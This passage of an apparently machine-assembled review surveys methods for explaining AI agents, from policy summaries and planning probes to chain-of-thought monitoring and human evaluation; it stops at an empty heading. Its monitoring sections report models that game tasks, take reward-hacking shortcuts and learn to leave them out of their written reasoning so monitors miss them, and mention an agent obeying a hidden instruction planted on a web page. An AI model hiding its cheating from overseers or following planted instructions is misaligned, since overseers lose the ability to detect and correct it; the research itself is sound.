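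Other methods use different simple models. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with all states in one group and repeatedly splits it along important features. The resulting graph shows how the agent moves between groups, so a person can see an action in the context of what is likely to follow. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* learns a policy in symbolic form from the start. Because reading such a policy takes expertise, the method uses GPT-4 to explain it in words. Researchers have also reduced policies to short tips for people who do the task themselves.

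### Summaries written by language models

Language models can also describe a policy without first turning it into a tree. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) ran each agent 50 times in small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. A program turned every observation and action into a plain sentence. GPT-4 Turbo received these sentences, the rewards so far, a description of the task and instructions to look for patterns. It wrote ten summaries of each agent, and the program picked one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

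To detect invented content, the researchers asked six graduate students in reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video of each agent and write their own summaries. On average, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, with partial matches counting as half. The students then judged the model's points that they had not mentioned themselves. Counting the points they accepted at this stage, they supported 82% of the model's points on average. The model stated that one agent frequently checked for walls, but every student who assessed that agent rejected this. The test can be too strict, because the model had read about 50 runs and a rejected point may have been true of a run the students didn't see. It can also be too lenient, because a video doesn't show whether the stated reason for an action is correct.

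In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the text was better than a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video for understanding the agent. But when they had to match a summary to one of three agents, their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, readers of the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. However, the model's input contained only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not the reasons for its actions.

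A language model tends to fill such gaps with plausible goals for the agent. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2025) showed this with simulated rescue teams that had to clear rubble and treat victims. Some teams explored every room first, while others dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain moves that both kinds of team would make in the same state. When the prompt included examples of the agent's states and actions, GPT-4's explanations presented rescue as the agent's priority, and they identified the exploring teams' strategy in none of 20 cases. When the prompt included the path through a decision tree distilled from the policy, the explanations identified the strategy in 90% of those cases.

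These explanations concern single actions, but they can go wrong in the same way as a summary of the whole policy. An expert who checked them by hand found far less invented content in the ones based on the tree. In a study with 29 people, the tree-based explanations helped participants predict the agent's next action, and did about as well as a human expert's explanations. But participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented content. In interviews, some said they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy because those explanations could be true of another agent.

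### Training the explainer on its readers' predictions

Researchers can train a model to write explanations that help readers predict what the agent does, instead of checking explanations afterwards. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the explaining model the situation but hide the agent's decision, so the model can't just repeat the decision. Other language models read the explanation and estimate how likely each possible decision is. The explaining model gets a reward for each sentence that makes the actual decision seem more likely to them. Because their estimates can be wrong, another model learns from the estimates and supplies smoother rewards.

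In the game StarCraft II, GPT-4o could infer the agent's decision from 76% of the explanations, compared with 58% when the explainer had learned only from example explanations. The human test used maths questions. Its 45 participants each saw only three samples, and they reached the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 64% for the best rival method. A clear explanation of a maths problem leads readers to the answer anyway, so this result doesn't show that people would understand a game-playing agent better.

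The training also rewards explanations for being predictive, so they may still be unfaithful, as in the example of the wet floor and the yellow sign.

### Teams whose members see only part of the scene

A policy is harder to summarise when several agents share a task and each sees only its own surroundings. Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and robot 2 puts out a fire, and then the two lift a beam together. Robot 3 treats a victim elsewhere. The robots' separate records show that the rubble was cleared and the fire put out before the beam was lifted, but not whether robot 3 treated the victim before or after the lift.

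Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combine such records in a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows run from earlier tasks to later ones. The program makes a box for each task, notes which agents took part, and draws an arrow between two tasks only if some agent did one directly after the other. It then removes any arrow that other arrows already imply. In this example, arrows lead from the rubble and the fire to the beam, while the victim has no arrow to any of them.

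The program also answers questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. Its answers distinguish what must happen from what may happen. If a user asked when the robots lift the beam, it would answer that they must first clear the rubble and put out the fire, and may also need to treat the victim.

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people. Participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the summaries, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate graph for each agent. They rated the summaries significantly higher on completeness but not on the other six qualities, which included satisfaction and trust. In a second study, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour significantly better with the new answers for all three types of question, and rated these answers higher on all seven qualities. In both studies, the baseline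 was an adapted single-agent method that didn't represent cooperation, which made the baseline easier to outperform. The participants were recruited through university mailing lists and were mostly in their twenties.

The answers are less useful when the agents work more independently. In a simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the explanations contained 153 conditions that might matter and none that had to hold.

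### States that a summary never shows

All these methods can miss rare states. If a robot meets an ambulance on one trip in a thousand, 50 simulated trips have about a 5% chance of including one. HIGHLIGHTS cannot select a state that did not occur in those trips, and a language model cannot describe it. Even if an ambulance appears, the robot may have met too few in training to estimate that state's Q-values well, so the state may get a low importance score.

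A written summary can also lose a rare event at a later stage. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extends SySLLM to records that are too long for the language model. The model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. It looks for general patterns in each of these rounds, of which there are at least two, and any of them could leave out a single ambulance.

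The team summaries have a related problem. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so each diagram describes a plan that the team followed in only one run.

A summary can also make rare events seem common. If one of five clips shows a near miss, viewers may think near misses happen often. Amir and Amir therefore recommend showing how likely each state is.

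A decision tree gives an action for every state, including one with an ambulance. But if the training data contained no ambulances, that action comes from a rule learned from other situations, and the network might act differently. A developer can check this by starting the simulator with an ambulance in the road, but only if they think to test that case.

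## Do the agent's internals or its own words reveal its reasons?

Clips, trees and written summaries describe an agent from the outside. To find out what produced an action, a developer can also look at the activity inside the network and, with a language-model agent, at the reasoning it writes before it acts. Both can mislead. A signal inside the delivery robot's network might track the wet floor without affecting the route, and a language model might write that it avoided the water when it was reacting to the yellow sign. The developer can test either kind of evidence by changing the supposed reason, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether the action changes.

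### Looking for a plan inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost, so a good player has to think ahead. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no explicit component for predicting the results of its moves. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps. Yet agents of this design solve more levels when given extra time to compute, as one would expect of a planner.

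The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has a memory with the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates them in three rounds of calculation before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would record two things about a square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

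Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. An observer can fill in the correct values only after watching the rest of the game.

To look for these concepts, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a concept from a network's internal activity. For each value k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k. It multiplies them by the square's 32 numbers, g, and adds up the results:

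score of k = w_k · g

The probe's answer is the value with the highest score. With only 160 weights, such a probe could hardly work out a Sokoban plan by itself. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the network's memory. They used 3,000 games for training and another 1,000 for testing. The correct value for most squares is "never", so they scored the probes with a measure that gives all five values equal weight.

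The probes that read the memory did far better than the baseline. Giving the probes the eight neighbouring squares as well helped the baseline considerably but made little difference to the memory probes. The agent therefore seems to store information about each square at that square.

This result shows that the network has computed something about its own future moves, but not yet that the agent uses it. The baseline probes receive at most nine squares as input, while any competent player has to combine information from the whole board, so the memory might predict the moves without causing them.

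### How the plan takes shape

When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although an arrow was often missing. The routes grew over several rounds of calculation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first showed a short route for a box, then a longer one once the short route proved impossible. In another, the agent changed which target a box was heading for.

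Bush and colleagues measured this development by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation. The arrows matched the agent's later moves better as the rounds went on.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the agent's plan changes from a poor route to a better one, but a plan can change without the agent comparing the routes.

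### Changing the plan to change the moves

The decisive experiment wrote a different plan into the agent's memory. To make the agent represent a square as having the value k, the researchers added the probe's own weights to the numbers stored there:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the two routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. Each set was made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

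| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. They may have succeeded so often because the levels have only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short route leaves the long one. The clearest result therefore comes from changing the box's path in the third layer, where the probe weights worked about twenty times as often as random ones. After the interventions, the arrows also changed to show the long route, which suggests that the agent was following a new plan.

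Bush and colleagues also examined the agent every million steps early in its training. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans accurately. Many abilities improve together during training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the steering results.

The study shows that an agent can learn to plan without an explicit world model, if planning means forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on the result. An earlier, stricter definition requires an explicit model. The researchers found similar evidence in agents with more or fewer rounds of calculation, in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

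All these games take place on a grid, which made it easier to guess what the agent might store and where. A probe finds only the concepts someone thinks to look for. If a delivery robot had a similar memory, its supervisor could read the intended route before the robot set off. The supervisor would still need other methods to learn whether the robot preferred that route because of the risk of falling or the dirt on its wheels.

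### Signs of failure inside a language-model agent

A language-model agent has no such map of squares, and its task may have no map at all. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) looked for the more general concept of whether the agent is on course to succeed. They studied Llama-2-7B, a small language model trained to carry out household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations. In one run, it had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It sensibly searched the shelves first, then acted as if the roll were in a drawer that did not exist.

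The final outcome doesn't show at which step such a run went wrong. The researchers therefore let the agent continue from each step several times and used the results to give the step its own reward. They turned these rewards into labels with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a reference set. Each step gets a score α for how unusual it is, and its p-value is

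p = (number of reference steps with a score of at least α + 1) / (number of reference steps + 1)

Suppose the reference set contains 99 successful steps and only three score at least as high as the new step. Then p is 4/100, or 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, the method labels the new step a failure. It mislabels at most 5% of steps that belong with the successful ones. This guarantee assumes that the steps are independent draws from the same distribution, which consecutive steps of a single run generally are not.

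Linear probes could then distinguish successful from failing steps with high accuracy, across different layers and different points in a run. In preliminary experiments, steering the internal activity toward success also improved the agent's results. The concept is therefore useful for early warning but explains little. A developer would learn when the search for the paper roll went wrong, but not why the model acted as if there were a drawer.

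### Testing written reasoning with a planted hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text looks like the explanation that other agents lack, and people can read it without probes, so developers use it to watch for misbehaviour. Researchers need experiments to test whether it is faithful to the model's actual reasons.

In one common test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt. Suppose a booking agent chooses Hotel A in 20 of 100 runs. When the researchers add a remark in which the user guesses that Hotel A is best, the agent chooses it in 70 of 100 runs. Its reasoning mentions the remark in only 15 of those 70. The agent would probably have chosen Hotel A anyway in about 20 of them. So in at least 35 runs, the remark changed the choice and the reasoning didn't mention it, though the calculation doesn't identify which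 runs those were.

Another test edits the model's written reasoning. Researchers might replace "Hotel A is near the station" with "Hotel A is far from the station" and let the model continue from there. If it picks another hotel, the sentence affected its choice. If it still picks Hotel A, the sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected for the error without showing this in its text.

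*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, measures how well a second model can detect a behaviour by reading the first model's reasoning, and some of its tests use interventions. The monitor's score is the share of cases of the behaviour it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In practical settings, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The paper describes frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

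This standard is lower than faithfulness. A monitor can detect that a booking agent followed the user's guess even if the agent's stated reason is false, as long as its written reasoning contains some clue.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how well a monitor could detect models' reliance on leaked answers and users' opinions planted in maths problems and other questions. It compared models that reason in words with models that carry out this reasoning in internal activity. The monitor's success depended less on this difference than on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals. One relevant feature of a task was whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that supports it. A copied answer to a maths problem needs steps that lead to it, whereas someone can invent a plausible case for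 choosing almost any hotel.

Researchers can also change a suspected motive without relying on the written reasoning. *Why do models task game* examines models that seek credit for a task without doing what the user intended. Changing DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and the points for partial success affected whether it did this, which would not happen if the behaviour were a crude habit. The result identifies influences on the behaviour but doesn't show whether the model would mention them.

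### When training penalises the reasoning

If developers can see a model planning to cheat, they may want to penalise it for writing such plans. The model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by leaving the plan out of its written reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, summarises OpenAI experiments in which models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intentions this way.

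Google measured a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

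These percentages measure different things, but a rough calculation relates them. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts increased as much as their signs did, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the 61% drop in vocabulary overstates the drop in openly discussed shortcuts, and a developer who counted suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was cheating more.

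In a comparable Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison is the best evidence that the pressure made the model mention its shortcuts less, although it involves only one small run of each kind. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses such incidents and warns that they can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. If developers use an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model may partly inherit the habit. The post also says that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

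Reasoning can also become unfaithful when nobody penalises its content. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions that Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found this effect when training used a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to that of its earlier version. This is plausibly because the earlier version rarely wrote about cheating, so text that admits to it incurs a larger penalty.

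Training may be able to undo some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, present a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The measure is mutual information, where C is the reasoning, Y is the output and H stands for uncertainty:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

If a robot goes up or right equally often, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about its direction. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the direction correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits. The method needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour and no monitor, so the model isn't rewarded for fooling one. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. It also helped with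 models they had not altered.

However, reasoning that predicts an action well may still give the wrong cause, as with the wet floor and the yellow sign.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. If a model can plan a ten-step trip internally, the text may contain none of the planning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved with lower perplexity, meaning the base model predicted text more accurately, and with some changes to the network's design. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Developers can hardly avoid the problem by giving up better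 text prediction, because it is one of the main goals of training a base model.

OpenAI also studied how well models can control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model that is good at this might be able to hide a plan even while writing it out. In March 2026, OpenAI reported reassuring results: frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and in two families of open-weight models this ability declined with further training and longer reasoning. By November, it had found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase the ability. The two findings may reflect different models and training methods, but the earlier one is no longer a good basis for assuming that more training will keep reasoning transparent.

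Both abilities are indirect measures, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that can plan silently may still write its plans down. But OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, and there are already signs of this. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. According to the post, there is currently no promising replacement for this kind of monitoring, although OpenAI is investing in other methods.

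### Tracing an action through the record

Some methods ignore the agent's explanation and look for the parts of its trace that led to an action. If an airline's agent cancels a booking after a long conversation, those parts could include the airline's rules, the customer's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls.

The simplest method, called leave-one-out, removes one part at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

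score of part j = log P(action | whole trace) − log P(action | trace without j)

This again tests an explanation by changing the supposed reason. Like removing one feature at a time, it misses parts that can substitute for each other, such as two messages that both contain the booking number. It also needs a separate calculation for each part, so longer traces take more computation.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing such methods, with more than 1,300 traces covering ordinary actions, unsafe actions and refusals. A language model helped annotate the traces, and people checked the annotations. Each trace has one main cause, and some unsafe actions also have a chain of further steps. For example, if an agent reads an attacker's hidden instruction on a web page, adds it to its plan and then carries it out, the instruction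 is the main cause and the plan is part of the chain.

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main cause of an action depends on the question being asked. The rules and the customer's confirmation explain why the airline's agent cancelled at all, while the customer's first request explains where the agent got the booking number. The paper's benchmark, A³Bench, therefore pairs each action with a specific question. Its 1,396 questions ask which rule an action followed, where a detail came from, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the sources they both checked.

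Liu and colleagues' method doesn't need access to the model that acted, which companies often keep closed. A small open model reads the trace and compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as proceeding without that booking number. The method then computes how sensitive this comparison is to each word or part of a word i. It multiplies this sensitivity, aᵢ, by a factor that grows with the word's relevance to the auditor's question, Rᵢ:

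wᵢ = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ / τ)

The setting τ determines how much relevance counts. A message's score is the sum of these weights divided by the square root of its number of words. A message of 100 words with a weight of 0.01 each scores 1/10 = 0.1, while a message of four words with a weight of 0.1 each scores 0.4/2 = 0.2. Without the division, the long message would score higher just because of its length.

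The researchers tested the method on 1,041 questions about agents that ran on GPT-4.1. These results use Granite 3.3-2B as the small model. ContextCite, an existing method, removes various combinations of parts.

| Method | Correct source ranked first | Correct source in the top three | Calculations per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 38% | 54% | 64 forward passes | 16.0 |
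| Leave-one-out | 32% | 51% | About 41 forward passes | 12.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 57% | 77% | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass | 2.8 |

An audit of 1,000 questions would take about 47 minutes with the new method, compared with more than four hours with ContextCite. The advantage depends on the small model, though. With Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out ranked the correct source first more often (45% compared with 38%), although the new method more often ranked it in the top three.

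The full system combines three small models. If all three rank the same part of the trace first, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their top candidates. The system found the correct source for 64.5% of questions, while the best of the frontier models that read the whole trace found it for 60.4%. The system also took about 30% less time than the fastest of those frontier models.

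Even a correct answer describes only the visible record. Liu and colleagues state that they do not trace causes inside the acting model. The small model shows what would have influenced its own judgement, and the benchmark tests whether this agrees with the annotators. If the airline's agent cancelled the booking because of a habit from its training, no message in the trace was the main cause, but a method that ranks messages will still rank one first.

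## How can we tell whether people understand the agent better?

An explanation can correctly identify the cause of an action without helping its reader understand the agent. Researchers test people's understanding in several ways. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out that each assumes a different definition of understanding. In questionnaires, understanding means feeling that one understands the agent; in prediction tests, it means being able to predict what the agent does; and in fidelity scores, it means having a simpler model that gives similar results. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

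### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

Questionnaires are cheap and suit any kind of explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether questionnaire ratings can distinguish real explanations from placebos, which sound like explanations but tell people nothing new. In the study, 189 people practised choosing the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim Social Security pensions. Everyone saw the correct age after each practice case. A third also got a real reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got a placebo, such as that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run, and the rest got no explanation.

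In a later test without help, people who had seen real reasons were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after placebos and 2.87 after no explanation. The difference from placebos was significant (p = 0.0025), but the difference from no explanation was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Yet the two groups that saw explanations were about equally satisfied with the agent, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. People who did better in the test rated the explanations as more helpful, but they had already seen their results by then.

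*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports the same pattern for chess puzzles. The placebo explanation was that a move was the most advantageous, while the real explanation was that it attacked two pieces at once. Both studies tested whether people had learned a task, which is easier to score than whether they understand an agent's policy.

Trust ratings have a further problem, because a good explanation of a bad agent should lower them.

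### Predicting actions and finding faults

The usual alternative to asking for a rating is to show people a situation and ask what the agent will do next. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that this works for most agents but that the answer may be easy to guess. An agent may also take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so people's predictions of one action may show little about how well they understand its overall behavior. In the strategy game with reward bars, for instance, people who could describe the agent well often mispredicted its next move.

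The explanation also must not reveal the answer. "Going up avoids the wet square" tells readers where the robot will go, even if they don't understand why. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) masks every part of a language model's explanation that could reveal the move. The strictest masking may also remove legitimate information, so results with it probably understate how much an explanation helps.

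Some studies test whether people can predict a model that imitates the agent, when they should test whether people can predict the agent itself. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning looked at a decision tree that imitates an agent and worked out the tree's action. If people read such a tree correctly 95% of the time, and the tree matches the agent in 80% of states, they will predict the agent's action correctly only about 76% of the time, not counting cases where they misread the tree but happen to name the agent's action.

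Finding a fault is closer to what developers do. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a test in which non-experts had to say which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship. According to Rachum and colleagues, explanations raised the share of people who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. Every participant saw the agents both with and without explanations, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

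*ACTER* (2024) found that non-experts were no better at diagnosing or correcting a failure when shown which other actions would have prevented it than when shown only the actions responsible.

In these tests, people know there is a fault to find. *ASQ-IT* (2023), for example, presents a tool for asking questions about an agent's behaviour. The researchers combined two driving agents so that a certain event turned an ordinary driver into one that tried to hit other cars. They told 13 participants about the collisions and asked what set them off, whereas a supervisor usually has to notice the collisions first.

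Rachum and colleagues want to measure whether an explanation helps someone repair the agent. In their planned benchmark, a language model that writes code receives a broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. The score is how well the repaired agent performs. One planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 points on the fifth move is then worth 10 × 0.3⁴ = 0.08 at the start, so the agent chooses a 1-point treasure right beside it instead. The benchmark includes a control without an explanation method, because the model might find the fault just by reading the code. Explanations that help a language model may not help a person. The researchers had not yet run the benchmark when they published the plan in August 2026.

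### Scores that need no participants

Automatic scores avoid the cost of recruiting people. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared seven methods that rank the features of a state by importance. One of their scores replaces the top-ranked features with zeros and checks how often the agent still chooses the same action. If the ranking is faithful, this should happen rarely. Another adds a little random noise to those features and measures how much the agent's output changes on average:

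score = E |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here x is the original state, x′ is the state with the noise, and f is the agent's output. A higher score is better.

These two scores can rank the same methods very differently. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers' own method came first of seven when scored with zeros and sixth when scored with noise. One possible reason is that zeros in this task represent an upright pole at rest on a centred cart. Instead of hiding information from the agent, they falsely indicate that the pole is balanced.

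Xiong and colleagues also score stability, which is high if an explanation changes little when the state changes slightly. A method that gave the same explanation for every state would get a perfect score. An explanation should also sometimes change abruptly, as when a slightly higher risk of falling makes the delivery robot switch to the dry route.

None of these scores measures whether a person can use the result. SARFA, which looks for features specific to the chosen action, came second of seven methods on the noise score in a basketball game whose states have 520 features. Its results in tests on people were very different.

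### Can people tell what an agent wants?

Towers and colleagues tested SARFA and three other kinds of explanation by asking people to identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. The first earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and the third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it lived, so it tried to die quickly.

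The 100 participants were crowdworkers from North America and the UK. In each question, they saw one moment of a game with an explanation and chose one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They answered four questions for each kind of explanation and said how confident they were in each answer. The confidence columns below combine "confident" and "very confident" answers.

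| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar episode from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the videos helped with every goal, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for pills and ghosts. They show what the agent did, which was apparently more useful for this question than showing why.

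The figure for expected rewards depends largely on the agent that tried to die. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. The minus sign would have been much less useful if two agents had received penalties.

Descriptions of the next action had a similar peak, at 46.5% for the agent that tried to survive. However, people chose survival for 144 of the 400 questions with these descriptions, although it was correct for only 100. They may simply have assumed that any agent would try to survive.

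With saliency maps, five of the 100 people got at least three of the four questions right, which is what guessing would produce. With videos, 44 did. The maps also seem to have misled people consistently, because the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

People were often confident when they were wrong. With descriptions of the next action, they were confident in more than half of their answers, but only 28% of those were correct. Of the "very confident" answers, only 21% were correct. Confidence was a better guide with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

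People rated how well they understood each kind of explanation and how easy it made the task, but these ratings did not correlate with their accuracy. Judged by the ratings alone, descriptions of the next action would have ranked almost level with the videos, and expected rewards would have ranked last.

The study used only one game, and its participants were crowdworkers, not the developers who would normally debug an agent. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, and the study had no attention checks after the opening questions. SARFA explains individual actions, but here it had to reveal a long-term goal from a single moment, whereas a developer could study an agent at many moments. Its result therefore does not show that it explains individual actions badly. The four answer choices made the task easier than real debugging, where the agent may be pursuing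 a goal that nobody has thought of. The study also had no condition without an explanation, so it is unclear how well people would have done from the game screen alone. The two most successful methods came from Towers's own earlier work, so a test by other researchers would be especially useful.

### Why measure feelings at all?

Before this study, Gyevnar and Towers had argued that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them. Ratings depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. Researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it for its purpose or on its intended audience. But Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings as a second measure. People may not adopt an explanation they dislike, and someone with a strong but false belief about an agent can be worse off than someone with no explanation.

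In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) make a stronger case for subjective measures. They developed a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels and gave it to 200 people, who also predicted whether a program would label sentences as positive or negative. People found the program more predictable when a heatmap rather than a bar chart showed which words mattered, but they did not predict its answers any better. When the researchers made the program more random, people predicted its answers less accurately but did not find it less predictable. If the researchers had measured only accuracy, they would not have learned that people hadn't noticed the change.

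These results support measuring both how predictable people find the program and how accurately they predict it, but not using the first measure in place of the second. The simple correlation between the two was only 0.05. A link did appear in a more flexible statistical model that accounted for trust and other factors. In that model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately. The program judged one sentence at a time, so the results may not apply to agents.

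Explanations also don't always affect confidence in the same way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw explanations of an AI's predictions, but their accuracy did not improve. In a study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, confidence was almost the same with and without explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models as the readers and found that explanatory text raised the models' confidence regardless of its content. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it is a reason for studies to include a placebo explanation.

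### What people believe before they get an explanation

People form theories about an agent just by watching it. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake. They then asked 34 others about videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medication. The observers talked about the agents' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning. Their estimates of how much the robots had learned also rose as the robots improved.

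Their theories about what caused this progress were less reliable. One observer thought the agent on the lake wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Another thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants, when it was only updating a table of Q-values. The questions may have encouraged such answers, since the interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and the later questionnaire included direct questions about goals and knowledge.

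Such assumptions can make an explanation seem more or less useful than it is. Someone who expects every agent to protect itself will predict a cautious robot's behavior correctly even if they learn nothing from the explanation, and may ignore a good explanation of a reckless one. Researchers can detect this by asking people for predictions before showing them the explanation, and by including agents that behave unexpectedly.

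### A procedure for a sound test

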